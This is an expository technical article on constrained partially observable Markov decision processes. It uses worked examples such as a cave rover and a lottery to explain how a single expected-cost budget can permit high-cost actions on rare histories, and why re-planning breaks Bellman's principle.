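# Unsafe actions on rare histories under average cost limits in partially observable planning

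## Planning with hidden state and an average cost budget

A constrained partially observable Markov decision process (C-POMDP) models an agent, such as a robot or a piece of control software, that makes a series of decisions without seeing the full state of the world. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost under a fixed limit. The cost can represent anything the designer wants to keep low, such as damage, energy use, collisions, or money. Engineers and AI researchers use the model where safety or scarce resources matter as much as performance. However, the limit applies to an average over everything that might happen, and it applies only once, before the agent has observed anything. A plan can therefore meet the limit and still have the agent do something dangerous in situations that rarely come up.

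### States, histories and beliefs

The C-POMDP extends an older model, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP has a set of states, a set of actions and a set of observations, and time runs in steps. At each step the world is in some state $s$. The agent takes an action $a$ and earns a reward $R(s,a)$, and the world moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s,a,s')$. The agent does not see $s'$. It gets an observation $o$ instead, with probability $Z(s',a,o)$, which is a clue about the new state and possibly a misleading one. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the world got there.)

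So all the agent has to go on is its history $h$, the sequence of actions it has taken and observations it has received. Histories multiply fast: with three actions and two observations there are 6 possible histories after one step and 7,776 after five. Fortunately the agent can usually work with something more compact. Its belief $b$ is the probability distribution over states that follows from the history by Bayes' rule. As Isom, Meyn and Braatz (2008), in *Piecewise Linear Dynamic Programming for Constrained POMDPs*, note, the belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it keeps everything in the history that helps to predict what comes next. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new belief is

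$$b'(s') = \frac{Z(s',a,o)\,\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{P(o \mid b,a)}.$$

The sum gives the probability of each new state before the observation arrives. The factor $Z$ then gives more weight to states that make the observation more likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Take a tunnel that is either rocky or clear, with probability 0.5 each, and a sensor that is right 80% of the time. The tunnel does not change, so the sum over $T$ drops out. Suppose the sensor reads "rocky". The chance of a rocky tunnel together with that reading is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The chance of a clear tunnel together with that reading is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The new probability of rocks is therefore 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. Had the sensor read "clear", it would have been 0.2. A second, independent "rocky" reading would take the belief from 0.8 to about 0.94. (The prior and the sensor accuracy come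 from Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, where a rover has to choose between two tunnels in a cave.)

### The C-POMDP problem

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the agent an action, or a probability for each action, whatever it has seen so far. The usual way to score a policy is its reward-value, the expected discounted sum of rewards from the initial belief $b_0$:

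$$V_R^\pi(b_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R(b_0,a_0) + \gamma\,R(b_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 R(b_2,a_2) + \cdots\big], \qquad R(b,a) = \sum_s R(s,a)\,b(s).$$

Here $b_1$ and $a_1$ are the belief and action after one step, and later subscripts follow the same pattern. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later steps. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 two steps from now counts as 8.1. The designer of a constrained model also assigns a cost $C(s,a) \ge 0$ to each state and action. The cost-value $V_C^\pi(b_0)$ is the same formula with $C$ in place of $R$.

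Discounting costs is convenient, but not everyone favours it. Walraven and Spaan (2018) argue in *Column Generation Algorithms for Constrained POMDPs* that "discounted resource consumption" has no clear meaning in most applications. Burning a litre of fuel next week, for example, still uses a litre. They therefore plan over a fixed number of steps without discounting. In *Approximate Linear Programming for Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Poupart, Malhotra and colleagues describe a useful special case in which disastrous states have a cost of 1, all others have a cost of 0, costs are not discounted, and the run ends at the first disaster. The expected total cost is then the probability of disaster, so a budget of 0.01 limits that probability to 1%.

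With these pieces the C-POMDP problem is short:

$$\max_\pi \; V_R^\pi(b_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_C^\pi(b_0) \le \hat{c}.$$

The number $\hat{c}$ is the budget. A problem can have several kinds of cost, each with its own budget, but one is enough here. The constraint is a single inequality on the cost-value at $b_0$, the agent's belief before it has done or seen anything. The problem sets no limit on the cost-value at any later belief.

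Designers set a separate cost budget, rather than subtracting the cost from the reward and solving an ordinary POMDP, mostly because nobody knows in advance how much weight to put on the cost. Operators of real systems tend to think in limits. Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *Point-Based Value Iteration for Constrained POMDPs*, give the example of a spoken dialogue system that should finish quickly. Its operators know what task completion rate they need, but have a hard time with the abstract value function of a POMDP. Isom and colleagues mention the upkeep of bridges and airframes, where inspection is imperfect and the natural requirement is a failure probability of about one in a million. Other uses include rovers and battery-powered robots with limited energy, maintenance of many assets from one budget, and electric vehicles that charge from a grid of limited capacity. Jamgochian, Corso and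 Kochenderfer (2022), in *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent*, apply the model to storing carbon dioxide underground, where the operator must avoid leaks without knowing the exact shape of the rock.

Researchers still use this formulation. In *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Gan and Mandal (2026) want a stricter rule but still describe the limit on expected total cost as central to safe reinforcement learning, in which AI agents learn by trial and error under safety requirements. In October 2026, in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem, with its one inequality at the start, for an agent that has to learn without a model of its environment.

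### Two averages inside one constraint

Jamgochian and colleagues call C-POMDP budgets "hard" and "inviolable". These terms are easy to misread, because the budget limits the expected cost, and a single run can still exceed it. Poupart and colleagues warn of this right after stating the problem.

The expectation folds together two quite different averages. One runs over the hidden state, given a history. If the belief puts 0.8 on rocks, and driving over rocks costs 1, then driving in has an expected cost of 0.8. The other average runs over the histories themselves, because at the start the agent does not know what it will observe. Zaccaria and colleagues separate the two in an appendix by rewriting the problem so that each history counts as a fully visible state. The cost of an action at a history is then already an average over hidden states, and the cost-value averages these costs over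 the histories that the policy can produce. For histories of any given length,

$$V_C^\pi(b_0) = \sum_h P^\pi(h)\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{total discounted cost} \mid h].$$

The expectation on the right is the conditional cost of a history, which is the expected total cost given that this history has occurred. Suppose costs are not discounted, and an agent takes one sensor reading at the tunnel and then drives in regardless of the result. The conditional cost is 0.8 after a "rocky" reading and 0.2 after a "clear" one. Each reading has probability 0.5, so the policy's cost-value is 0.5, which satisfies a budget of 0.5.

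When the agent drives in after a "rocky" reading, it cannot find out whether the rocks are really there. Given what it knows, the risk is 0.8. The 0.5 figure averages in the low risk after a "clear" reading, even though the agent knows it did not get that reading. The dispute about C-POMDPs concerns this averaging over histories.

The average over hidden states is much harder to give up. Poupart and colleagues advise against limiting the actual cost of every run because a designer can rarely rule out a crash or system failure in a random environment. A strict limit therefore often leaves no admissible policy, or only policies so cautious that they usually perform badly. Ho and colleagues, who object strongly to the C-POMDP constraint, keep the average over hidden states for much the same reason.

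A count of runs over budget is therefore weak evidence about averaging over histories. In *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent*, Stocco, Chundi and colleagues (2024) tested planners on a small problem with a tiger behind one of two doors. The agent can listen, with some error, or open a door. With a budget of 0.9, a standard planner had a mean cost of 0.66 over 100 runs but went over the budget in 59 of them. The planner tended to open a door at once, without listening first. Overruns of that kind come from bad luck with the hidden state, because the agent has heard no warning that it could ignore.

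Only a budget of zero leaves no room for runs that incur a cost. Costs cannot be negative, so an average of zero requires a cost of zero in practically every run. The carbon storage problem has a budget of zero, yet two planners that Stocco and colleagues tried exceeded it in 8 and 9 runs out of 10, though with a mean cost of only about 0.001. The approximate search caused these violations, not the way the designers wrote the constraint.

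### The multiplier

Most methods for solving C-POMDPs put a price on cost. The price is the multiplier $\lambda$, in units of reward per unit of expected cost, and it turns the constrained problem into

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \left[ V_R^\pi(b_0) - \lambda\left(V_C^\pi(b_0) - \hat{c}\right)\right].$$

The expression in brackets is the Lagrangian. This is still the same problem, as the inner minimum for a given policy shows. If the policy is over budget, increasing $\lambda$ lowers the expression without bound, so the policy can never be the maximum. If the policy is within budget, the minimum is at $\lambda = 0$, where the expression equals the policy's reward-value.

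For a fixed $\lambda$, maximising the Lagrangian is an ordinary POMDP with reward $R - \lambda C$, so ordinary algorithms can handle it. The solver then checks the resulting policy's expected cost, raises $\lambda$ if the policy is over budget, lowers it if the policy is under budget, and repeats. Zaccaria and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ this way between rounds of learning. The designer no longer has to guess a weight for the cost, because the optimisation determines it.

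However, the same Lagrange multiplier applies at every belief, and it is set to satisfy a single cost constraint at $b_0$. Jamgochian and colleagues list this as a limitation of their planner because different beliefs call for different degrees of caution.

### Why the best policy may have to randomise

An ordinary POMDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a C-POMDP may not. Kim and colleagues show this with a very small problem. The agent starts in a good state and has one useful action, which it can take only once. Taking it earns 1 if the state is still good and nothing if the state has turned bad, and costs 1 either way. At each step the agent waits, a good state turns bad with probability 0.1, and the observations give no information about whether it has. The discount factor is 0.9 and the budget is 0.95.

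Acting at once would cost 1, which is over the budget of 0.95. The best deterministic policy within budget waits one step and then acts, for a discounted cost of 0.9 and a reward of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A randomized policy that acts at once with probability 0.95 and otherwise never acts has an expected cost and an expected reward of exactly 0.95. No policy within budget can earn more, because in this problem the expected reward never exceeds the expected cost.

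With a multiplier of 1, acting at once nets 1 − 1 = 0, the same as never acting, and waiting one step nets less (0.81 − 0.9 = −0.09). With any lower multiplier, acting at once is strictly best but exceeds the budget, and with any higher one, never acting is strictly best but uses none of it. The right multiplier is therefore 1. Because the two policies tie there, the multiplier alone doesn't determine how often the agent should follow each one, so that frequency has to be set from the budget.

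The same thing happens in general. Each deterministic policy can be plotted as a point, with its expected cost on the horizontal axis and its expected reward on the vertical axis. A coin flip between two policies gives a point on the straight line between them, so the best reward at each budget traces the upper edge of the cloud of points, with straight lines filling the gaps. The slope of that edge is $\lambda$. When the budget falls strictly between two adjacent corners of the edge, the optimum is a mixture of the policies at those corners. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) gives an example from sensor networks, where a transmission limit of 0.5 lies between the frequencies of two deterministic policies and the optimum has to mix them. Repeated adjustments to $\lambda$ came within 3.7% of that optimum after 40 rounds and within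 0.05% after 200.

The difference in cost between the two corners limits how much the coin flip can gain over the best deterministic choice within budget. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026), on the problem of which measurements to acquire, bounds this gain at $\lambda$ times that difference. For the problem of Kim and colleagues, the same reasoning gives a bound of 1, but the actual gain is 0.95 − 0.81 = 0.14, so the bound can be loose.

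Walraven and Spaan prove that, for a single agent with a single budget, some optimal solution mixes at most two policies. The agent needs only one weighted coin flip before it starts, and then follows the chosen policy to the end. In the problem of Kim and colleagues, the agent would follow the policy with an expected cost of 1, which is over the budget, with probability 0.95. It would do nothing the rest of the time, which would bring the average cost down to 0.95.

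## How a low average leaves room for dangerous actions on rare histories

### The cave rover

Ho and colleagues base their argument against the C-POMDP on the example of a rover in a cave. The rover can drive through tunnel A, which has rocks with probability 0.5, or take a detour through tunnel B. Rocks damage the wheels, which incurs a cost of 10. The cost budget is 5, with no discounting. If the rover heads for tunnel A, its sensor gives one reading on the way, which is right 80% of the time. The rover can still turn away after the reading.

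In the version that Ho and colleagues work out by hand, tunnel A earns 12 whatever the terrain, and taking the detour from the start earns 10 at an expected cost of 5. With the beliefs worked out earlier, entering tunnel A has an expected cost of 0.8 × 10 = 8 after a "rocky" reading and 0.2 × 10 = 2 after a "clear" one. The two readings are equally likely. A policy that enters tunnel A regardless of the reading therefore has a cost-value of

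$$0.5 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 2 = 5,$$

which is exactly the budget. The detour also costs 5 but earns 2 less. Turning away after either reading, or flipping a coin between tunnel A and the detour, also earns less than 12. So the optimal C-POMDP policy is to drive into tunnel A every time.

Just after a "rocky" reading, the rover has incurred no cost, so its whole budget of 5 remains. The optimal policy still goes on, at an expected cost of 8, although another action would keep the expected cost within 5 for less reward. Ho and colleagues call this stochastic self-destruction: on some histories, the policy takes an action whose expected cost exceeds the budget when an action within the budget is available. They explain that the C-POMDP allows this because a "rocky" reading was unlikely beforehand. In their example, though, the reading has a probability of 0.5, so the problem isn't limited to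 rare histories.

These figures follow the main text of the paper. The appendix describes the same example with a sensor that is right 85% of the time, which would make the two conditional costs 8.5 and 1.5. The average would still be 5, as it is for any accuracy $q$, because the conditional costs are $10q$ and $10(1-q)$. A more accurate sensor therefore raises the cost on the bad history without changing the average. With a perfect sensor, the rover would drive over rocks it had detected with certainty, at a cost of 10, and the policy would still meet the budget and beat the detour.

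Ho and colleagues also ran an ordinary POMDP solver, which ignores costs, on this example, and it also earned 12. So the rover enters tunnel A simply because doing so earns the most reward, and the budget doesn't prevent it. The example is good evidence that the average constraint permits a dangerous action after a clear warning, but it isn't evidence of how a planner distributes cost when the budget forces a choice.

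### How much one history may cost

The rover can afford a conditional cost of 8 after one reading because it expects only 2 after the other. The same bookkeeping gives a ceiling for any history in any C-POMDP. Take a history that occurs with probability $p$ under the policy, and let $m$ be the average conditional cost over all other histories of the same length. If the history itself has conditional cost $x$, the budget requires $px + (1-p)m \le \hat{c}$, and therefore

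$$x \;\le\; \frac{\hat{c} - (1-p)\,m}{p} \;=\; m + \frac{\hat{c} - m}{p}.$$

In the right-hand form, $\hat{c} - m$ is the average amount by which the other histories stay under the budget, and the formula divides that amount by $p$. For the rover, $\hat{c} = 5$, $m = 2$ and $p = 0.5$, which gives an allowance of 2 + 3/0.5 = 8, and the rover uses all of it.

The allowance grows as a history gets rarer. Suppose the budget is 1, one history has probability 0.01, and all other histories cost 0.5 on average. The allowance for the rare history is then 0.5 + 0.5/0.01 = 50.5. A policy can therefore average half its budget 99% of the time, cost fifty times its budget the other 1% of the time, and still satisfy the constraint.

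The designer could respond by lowering the budget. The table shows the effect of cutting it from 1 to 0.1, assuming the other histories again use half the budget.

| Probability of the history | Allowance, budget 1 | Allowance, budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 50.5 | 5.05 |
| 0.001 | 500.5 | 50.05 |

The smaller budget lowers every ceiling by a factor of ten, so the ratio of each ceiling to the budget stays the same. The ceiling also still grows with $1/p$, so a history ten times as rare has roughly the ceiling that the original history had under the larger budget.

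A designer could try to control rare histories through the budget alone. In the worst case, all other histories have zero cost, and a history with probability $p$ can have a conditional expected cost of up to $\hat{c}/p$. To keep this cost at or below 1 on every history with a probability of at least 0.001, the designer would need a budget of 0.001. That budget would also restrict ordinary histories, where an expected cost of 0.5 might be acceptable, and most of the lost reward would come from these common situations.

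If the conditional cost has a natural maximum $K$, the constraint stops limiting a history once the allowance reaches $K$, which happens when $p \le (\hat{c} - m)/(K - m)$. In the special case of Poupart and colleagues, the expected total cost is the probability of disaster, so $K = 1$. If the budget is 0.01 and the other histories carry a risk of 0.005, the constraint allows any single history with a probability below about 0.005 to lead to certain disaster.

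Individual histories are usually rare. An agent that receives one of two equally likely observations at each step has 1,024 possible observation sequences after ten steps, each with a probability of about 0.001. Any one of them could have a conditional cost of up to 1,024 times the budget if all the others cost nothing. They can't all have such a high cost, because the average across all the sequences must stay within the budget.

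The conditional cost includes what the agent has already incurred, so low early costs can leave room for high later ones. Gan and Mandal point out that an average constraint allows this offsetting within a trajectory, as well as offsetting between low-cost and high-cost trajectories. The rover example involves only offsetting between trajectories, because the rover incurs no cost before it reaches the tunnel. The two kinds of offsetting have different justifications. An agent that saves energy in the morning can use it in the afternoon, but a rover that gets a "rocky" reading gains nothing from the "clear" reading it might have had.

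### "Squander or save"

Chong, Miller and Adaska published a version of the allowance formula in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011), more than a decade before Ho and colleagues' paper. They study problems in which the agent sees the full state and the limit applies to a long-run average. Their paper responds to an older example by Moshe Haviv, in which the limit seems too strict at a later state. Theorem 3 gives the limit that an optimal policy actually obeys once it has reached a given state.

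The constraint requires the margin, which is the limit minus the cost, to be at least zero at the starting state $x$. Let $W$ be the margin that the optimal policy achieves from a given state, and let $y$ be a state that the policy may reach at time $t$. The theorem defines a quantity called the "residual slackness".

$$C_y(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[W(X_t) \mid X_t \ne y\big]\;\frac{P(X_t \ne y)}{P(X_t = y)},$$

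where $X_t$ is the state at time $t$. Under the theorem's conditions, the policy is optimal from $y$ onwards for a problem whose margin only has to be at least $C_y(x)$. When the other states have a margin to spare, $C_y(x)$ is negative and the limit at $y$ is looser than the original one. In the notation used above, the margin elsewhere is $\hat{c} - m$, so the cost at $y$ may exceed the budget by $(\hat{c}-m)(1-p)/p$. Adding that to $\hat{c}$ gives the same ceiling as before. As Chong and colleagues note, the size of the slackness grows as the probability of reaching $y$ falls.

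An example called "Squander or save" illustrates the theorem. A person plays the lottery and wins with a small probability $\varepsilon$. After losing, the person decides whether to buy a yacht, and after winning, whether to squander all the money. Each choice leads to a different life, with a fixed level of enjoyment and a fixed frequency of being broke. The constraint caps the expected frequency of being broke at 0.3.

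Losing is by far the more likely outcome, and a loser who buys a yacht is broke with frequency 0.4, which is too much. A loser who does without one stays 0.1 below the limit. For the winner, the residual slackness is

$$C_y(x) = 0.1\left(1 - \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

which becomes more and more negative as winning becomes less likely. For $\varepsilon$ below 1/11, Chong and colleagues conclude, the optimal choice for the winner is to squander. The limit actually gives way a little earlier. A frequency cannot exceed 1, and the winner's allowance, $0.2 + 0.1/\varepsilon$, reaches 1 at $\varepsilon = 1/8$. For a realistic lottery, with odds of one in ten million, the allowance would be about a million.

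Chong and colleagues argue that the winner can take more risks because winning was so unlikely, not because the winner has more money. A large prize would loosen the limit no more than a small one. They take this as a sign that something is wrong with the form of the constraint, as Haviv had argued.

Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, make the same criticism for robots with hidden state. An unlikely observation can leave the robot with an extremely unsafe belief, and an averaged constraint will not rule this out. Gan and Mandal give the example of a robot that arrives in a crowded area or a narrow passage near people. They argue that the risk of a collision from that point on should be acceptable in itself, however low it looked when the robot set out.

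### When the dangerous action is worth its price

The allowance is only a ceiling. It says how much harm a policy may do on a history, and an optimal policy needs some reason to do it. The Lagrangian shows what that reason is. Grouping the reward-value and cost-value by histories of one length turns it into

$$V_R^\pi(b_0) - \lambda\left(V_C^\pi(b_0) - \hat{c}\right) \;=\; \lambda\hat{c} + \sum_h P^\pi(h)\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\text{total reward} - \lambda \times \text{total cost} \mid h\big],$$

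with both totals discounted to the start.

Suppose the agent has a cautious and a dangerous action available at one history $h$. Let $\Delta R$ be the extra expected reward from choosing the dangerous one, counted from that point onwards, and let $\Delta C$ be the extra expected cost. The choice at $h$ has no effect on how likely $h$ was, and it doesn't touch the terms for other histories of the same length. Switching to the dangerous action therefore changes the Lagrangian by

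$$\gamma^t\,P^\pi(h)\,\big(\Delta R - \lambda\,\Delta C\big),$$

where $t$ is the number of steps taken so far. The factor in front is positive and multiplies everything else, so it cannot affect the sign. The dangerous action is better exactly when

$$\Delta R > \lambda\,\Delta C.$$

The probability of the history has cancelled out. If $\lambda$ is 2 and the dangerous action adds 10 to the expected cost, the action must add more than 20 to the expected reward to be chosen, whether the history occurs in half of all runs or in one run in a million. The probability of reaching a state is also absent from the optimality conditions that Chong and colleagues prove. At each reachable state, the best action maximises the sum of its immediate reward, the multiplier times its effect on the margin, and the value of what follows. Planners that search a tree of possible histories, such as the standard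 one that Stocco and colleagues tested, apply a similar rule at every node, with one shared multiplier.

The rarer a history is, the more harm an action there can cause without exceeding the average limit, but rarity does not itself create an incentive to act dangerously. If a dangerous action brings no extra reward, any positive $\lambda$ rules it out, even on a history that almost never occurs. A designer checking a C-POMDP policy for unsafe actions should look first at situations where a dangerous action earns much more reward than a safe one, such as a narrow passage where waiting for people to move would take a long time.

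Rarity does have an indirect effect, because a dangerous action on a rare history raises $\lambda$ less than the same action on a common one. Suppose again that the dangerous action has an extra cost of 10, and that its reward is 30 higher than the cautious action's. On a history with probability 0.5, it adds 5 to the cost-value. If the budget is 1, the solver has to raise $\lambda$ until the dangerous action is no longer better than the cautious one, which happens at $\lambda = 3$. On a history with probability 0.001, the same action adds only 0.01 to the cost-value, so the solver barely needs to adjust $\lambda$ and the policy still takes the action.

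When the budget is too loose to restrict the best policy, $\lambda = 0$ and the test becomes $\Delta R > 0$. Any gain in reward, however small, then justifies any expected cost at that history. A zero multiplier fits the cave rover, since the solver without a budget also earns 12. Being well under budget therefore does not guarantee a safety reserve at every history, because nothing in the objective favors lower-cost actions at any of them.

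Weighting cost equally across histories makes sense when the cost is money or fuel and the operator runs many missions from a shared budget. A unit spent after one history is then worth exactly as much as a unit spent after another, so the operator should spend where each unit yields the most reward. A uniform weight achieves this, while capping each history separately would waste part of the budget. The case for equal weighting is much weaker for a single rover with one set of wheels, or when the cost is harm to people in the passage, who get no benefit from the low risk on other occasions.

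### What the average does guarantee

The average constraint still gives some protection. When costs cannot be negative, the histories of a given length whose conditional cost is at least $k$ times the budget have a total probability of at most $1/k$. The proof takes one line. If those histories had a total probability above $1/k$, they alone would contribute more than $(1/k) \times k\hat{c} = \hat{c}$ to the cost-value, and the other histories could not subtract anything. This is Markov's inequality, applied to conditional costs. (It assumes a positive budget.)

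With a budget of 1, at most 10% of runs can reach a history with a conditional cost of 10 or more after any given number of steps, and at most 1% can reach one with a conditional cost of 100 or more. The cave rover's conditional cost of 8 is 1.6 times its budget, so the bound is 62.5% of runs, and the actual figure is 50%.

Over a whole run, the chance that the conditional cost *ever* reaches $k$ times the budget is also at most $1/k$. This follows from Ville's inequality because the conditional cost at each step is the average of its possible values at the next step.

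The bound is tight without further assumptions, since a history with probability $1/k$ can have a cost of exactly $k$ times the budget if all other histories have zero cost. The guarantee therefore limits the total probability of high-cost histories but does not cap the cost of the rarest ones. If an operator runs 10,000 missions with a budget of 1, up to about 100 of them can have a conditional cost of 100.

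Even this guarantee no longer holds if costs can be negative, as they might be if a designer counts recharging a battery as a negative energy cost. If 90% of histories have a conditional cost of −10 and the budget is 1, the remaining 10% can have a conditional cost of (1 + 9)/0.1 = 100, although the bound would limit histories with costs that high to 1%. The C-POMDP of Ho and colleagues requires costs of zero or more, but some related models don't, such as Gan and Mandal's, which allows costs between −1 and 1.

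Only a budget of zero prevents low costs on some histories from offsetting high costs on others, because practically every run must then cost nothing. Zhitnikov and Indelman make this point for a cost equal to the probability of being in an unsafe state. Under that cost, a zero budget requires every belief that the policy can reach to put no probability on unsafe states.

But a zero budget rules out trade-offs between hidden states as well as between histories. The cave rover could not enter tunnel A even after a "clear" reading, since a 20% chance of rocks still has an expected cost of 2. Zhitnikov and Indelman avoid this by defining the cost on the belief. The designer sets a required probability of safety, say 0.9. The cost is 1 whenever the probability of safety under the belief is below that threshold and 0 otherwise, and the budget is zero. The robot may then take a 10% risk because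 of what it cannot see, but it may not take a 50% risk after one observation and offset it with a lower risk after another. This model differs from an ordinary C-POMDP, because no cost function $C(s,a)$ on states and actions, averaged over the belief, can reproduce such a threshold.

A zero budget removes offsetting, but it also causes trouble for planners that rely on a multiplier $\lambda$, because they keep raising $\lambda$ as long as the estimated cost is above zero. Tree search tries unsafe actions in order to explore, and their costs enter the estimates even if the robot would never choose them. Zhitnikov and Indelman show the effect in a simulation of a robot vacuum cleaner that has to reach an exit without crossing a forbidden rectangle. In the run they plot, the standard planner made the robot so cautious that it stayed as far from the rectangle as it could and neglected its task.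 Their own planner, which deletes unsafe actions from the tree, avoided the rectangle and went to the exit.

### Coin flips as a second form of offsetting

The agent can balance costs across the results of its own coin flips as well as across observations. As described earlier, an optimal C-POMDP policy may choose at random between a policy that is over budget and one that is under it. If the history includes the result of the flip, the conditional cost is above the budget after one result and below it after the other.

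The allowance formula also applies when $p$ is the probability of choosing the riskier policy. In Kim and colleagues' problem, it gives 0.95/0.95 = 1, which equals the cost of acting immediately.

Ho and colleagues treat this kind of randomisation as a concrete form of stochastic self-destruction. One of their test problems has three tunnels and a cost budget of 1. The most rewarding tunnel has rocks with probability 0.8, and the policy with the highest reward costs about 1.6. A C-POMDP algorithm found a policy that took this tunnel 51% of the time, even after observing rocks there, and a less risky tunnel 49% of the time. Its mean cost was 1.01, close to the budget.

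There is an important difference between a coin and an observation. The world determines how likely an observation is, but the planner chooses the odds of the coin. It can therefore make a dangerous policy as rare as the budget requires. Suppose the budget is 1 and there are three policies to choose from:

- doing nothing, with no reward and no cost
- a moderate policy, with a reward of 5 and a cost of 1
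- an extreme policy, with a reward of 1,000 and a cost of 100.

The moderate policy fits the budget exactly. Following the extreme policy 1% of the time and doing nothing otherwise also has an expected cost of 1, and it has an expected reward of 10. This mixture is the C-POMDP optimum, even though the extreme policy's cost is a hundred times the budget. In this case the dangerous history is rare because the planner itself chooses the extreme policy only 1% of the time.

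Requiring deterministic policies is unlikely to solve the problem, because an optimal policy needs very little randomisation. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, prove that a problem with $M$ constraints has an optimal policy that uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one, provided that some policy meets the constraints. With a single budget, the policy randomises between two actions in at most one state and is deterministic everywhere else. Their theorem covers countably many states. With finitely many actions and observations, an agent can reach only countably many beliefs, so the result also applies to a C-POMDP, with beliefs as the states. For limits on a long-run average, González Hernández and Villarreal (2009), in *Optimal policies for constrained average-cost Markov decision processes*, show that a mixture of at most $M + 1$ deterministic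 policies is enough.

Requiring a deterministic policy would therefore change little about how the policy responds to observations. The optimal policy for the cave rover is already deterministic, and it still enters tunnel A after a "rocky" reading. Ho and colleagues also conclude from this example that the behaviour comes from how the C-POMDP states the problem, and that restricting the solution to deterministic policies does not remove it.

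In some problems the ban can even make rare histories more dangerous. Suppose that in "Squander or save", where each choice is all or nothing, the chance of winning the lottery is 1% and a loser would enjoy a yacht. Without a coin, the loser has to do without the yacht, and nearly all of the spare 0.1 goes unused. Only the winner's choice fits within that 0.1, because even a winner who is broke all the time adds just 0.01 to the expected frequency. The winner therefore squanders if squandering is any more enjoyable than saving.

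If the policy may randomise, the loser buys the yacht about half the time, which uses up the unused budget. The multiplier is then positive and equals the yacht's extra enjoyment per unit of extra time spent broke. The winner squanders only if squandering offers more enjoyment per unit than the yacht does. So the probability of a history cancels out of the decision only when the policy may randomise. When it may not, the decision depends on whether the whole dangerous action fits into the unused budget, and on a rare history it nearly always does.

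## Why re-planning contradicts the original plan, and whether that is a fault

Robots often re-plan after each observation. The planner solves the problem again from the new belief, and the robot carries out only the first action of the new plan. In an ordinary POMDP, a planner that calculates exactly will find the original plan again, or one that is just as good. In a C-POMDP, re-planning does not necessarily make the robot safer. The cave rover reconsiders tunnel A after a "rocky" reading but can still end up worse off than if it had never headed for tunnel A.

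### Bellman's principle of optimality

Re-planning is harmless in an ordinary POMDP because of Bellman's principle of optimality: whatever the first action and observation are, the rest of an optimal policy is optimal for the situation they lead to. If $V^*(b)$ is the best reward-value from belief $b$, and $b^{a,o}$ is the belief after action $a$ and observation $o$, then

$$V^*(b) = \max_a \Big[ R(b,a) + \gamma \sum_o P(o \mid b,a)\, V^*(b^{a,o}) \Big].$$

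The planner can find the best continuation for each possible next belief separately and then pick the action. This works because, if a better continuation existed after one observation, the agent could switch to it without changing its behaviour after any other observation. Computer scientists call this property optimal substructure, meaning that the best solution to a problem contains the best solutions to smaller problems, which a solver can handle independently.

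With a budget, the switch may not be possible. A better continuation can have a higher expected cost, and whether it fits the budget depends on the policy's expected cost on other histories. The cave rover is allowed to enter tunnel A at an expected cost of 8 after a "rocky" reading only because it expects a cost of 2 after a "clear" one. If a further hazard raised that 2 to 3, the average would be 5.5, which is over the budget, and the rover could no longer enter after both readings. The belief at the "rocky" history, and the rewards and costs of the actions available there, would still be the same.

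Ho and colleagues conclude that a planner cannot solve the subproblem at one history without knowing what the policy does at other histories. It could add that information to each subproblem, but then it would need the optimal policy for the whole problem before it could solve the parts.

For problems with a visible state and a limit on a long-run average, Chong and colleagues show that part of Bellman's principle still holds, because their optimality conditions are satisfied with the same multiplier at every state the policy can reach. But starting from a later state, the policy may exceed the original limit, as the rover's does, or leave so much of the limit unused that a better policy exists.

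### Haviv's example

Moshe Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) gives an example of the second case. A system starts in state $x$. With probability 0.5 it enters chain 1, a group of states that it never leaves and where it earns nothing. Otherwise it reaches state $y$, where the agent makes the only decision in the problem. Action $a$ leads to chain 2, which earns 10 per step, and action $b$ leads to chain 3, which earns 20 per step. The constraint limits the expected share of time spent in bad states to 0.125. That share is 0.2 in chain 1 and 0.1 in chain 3.

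A policy that chooses $b$ has an expected share of

$$0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.15,$$

which is over the limit, so the agent has to choose $a$. (If chain 2 is safe enough, a coin flip could allow $b$ some of the time, but never more than half.) For an agent that starts at $y$, however, $b$ is clearly the right choice, because 0.1 is within the limit and the reward is twice as high.

Chain 1 causes the difference. It contributes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the average, which leaves 0.025 for the half of all runs that reach $y$, or a limit of 0.05 once the agent is there. The allowance formula gives the same figure. Here a high cost on another history rules out an action that looks acceptable at $y$, whereas in the rover example low costs on another history allowed a dangerous action.

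Changing only the probability of reaching $y$ changes the answer. At 0.75 or more, the agent may choose $b$ every time. Below 0.375, no policy meets the limit, even if the agent could avoid bad states completely after $y$. But once the agent reaches $y$, it knows it has escaped chain 1, and the earlier probability does not affect what happens next.

### Time consistency

Economists and control theorists discuss this problem under the name "time consistency". Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara (2022), in *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation*, loosely describe it as meaning that a decision maker who solves the problem at the start never has reason to question the solution later. Chong and colleagues quote a different definition, from Alexander Shapiro, under which a decision should not depend on scenarios that the decision maker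 already knows cannot happen. Haviv's example is time inconsistent under both definitions if the limit stays at 0.125, but the definitions give different results once the limit may change along the way.

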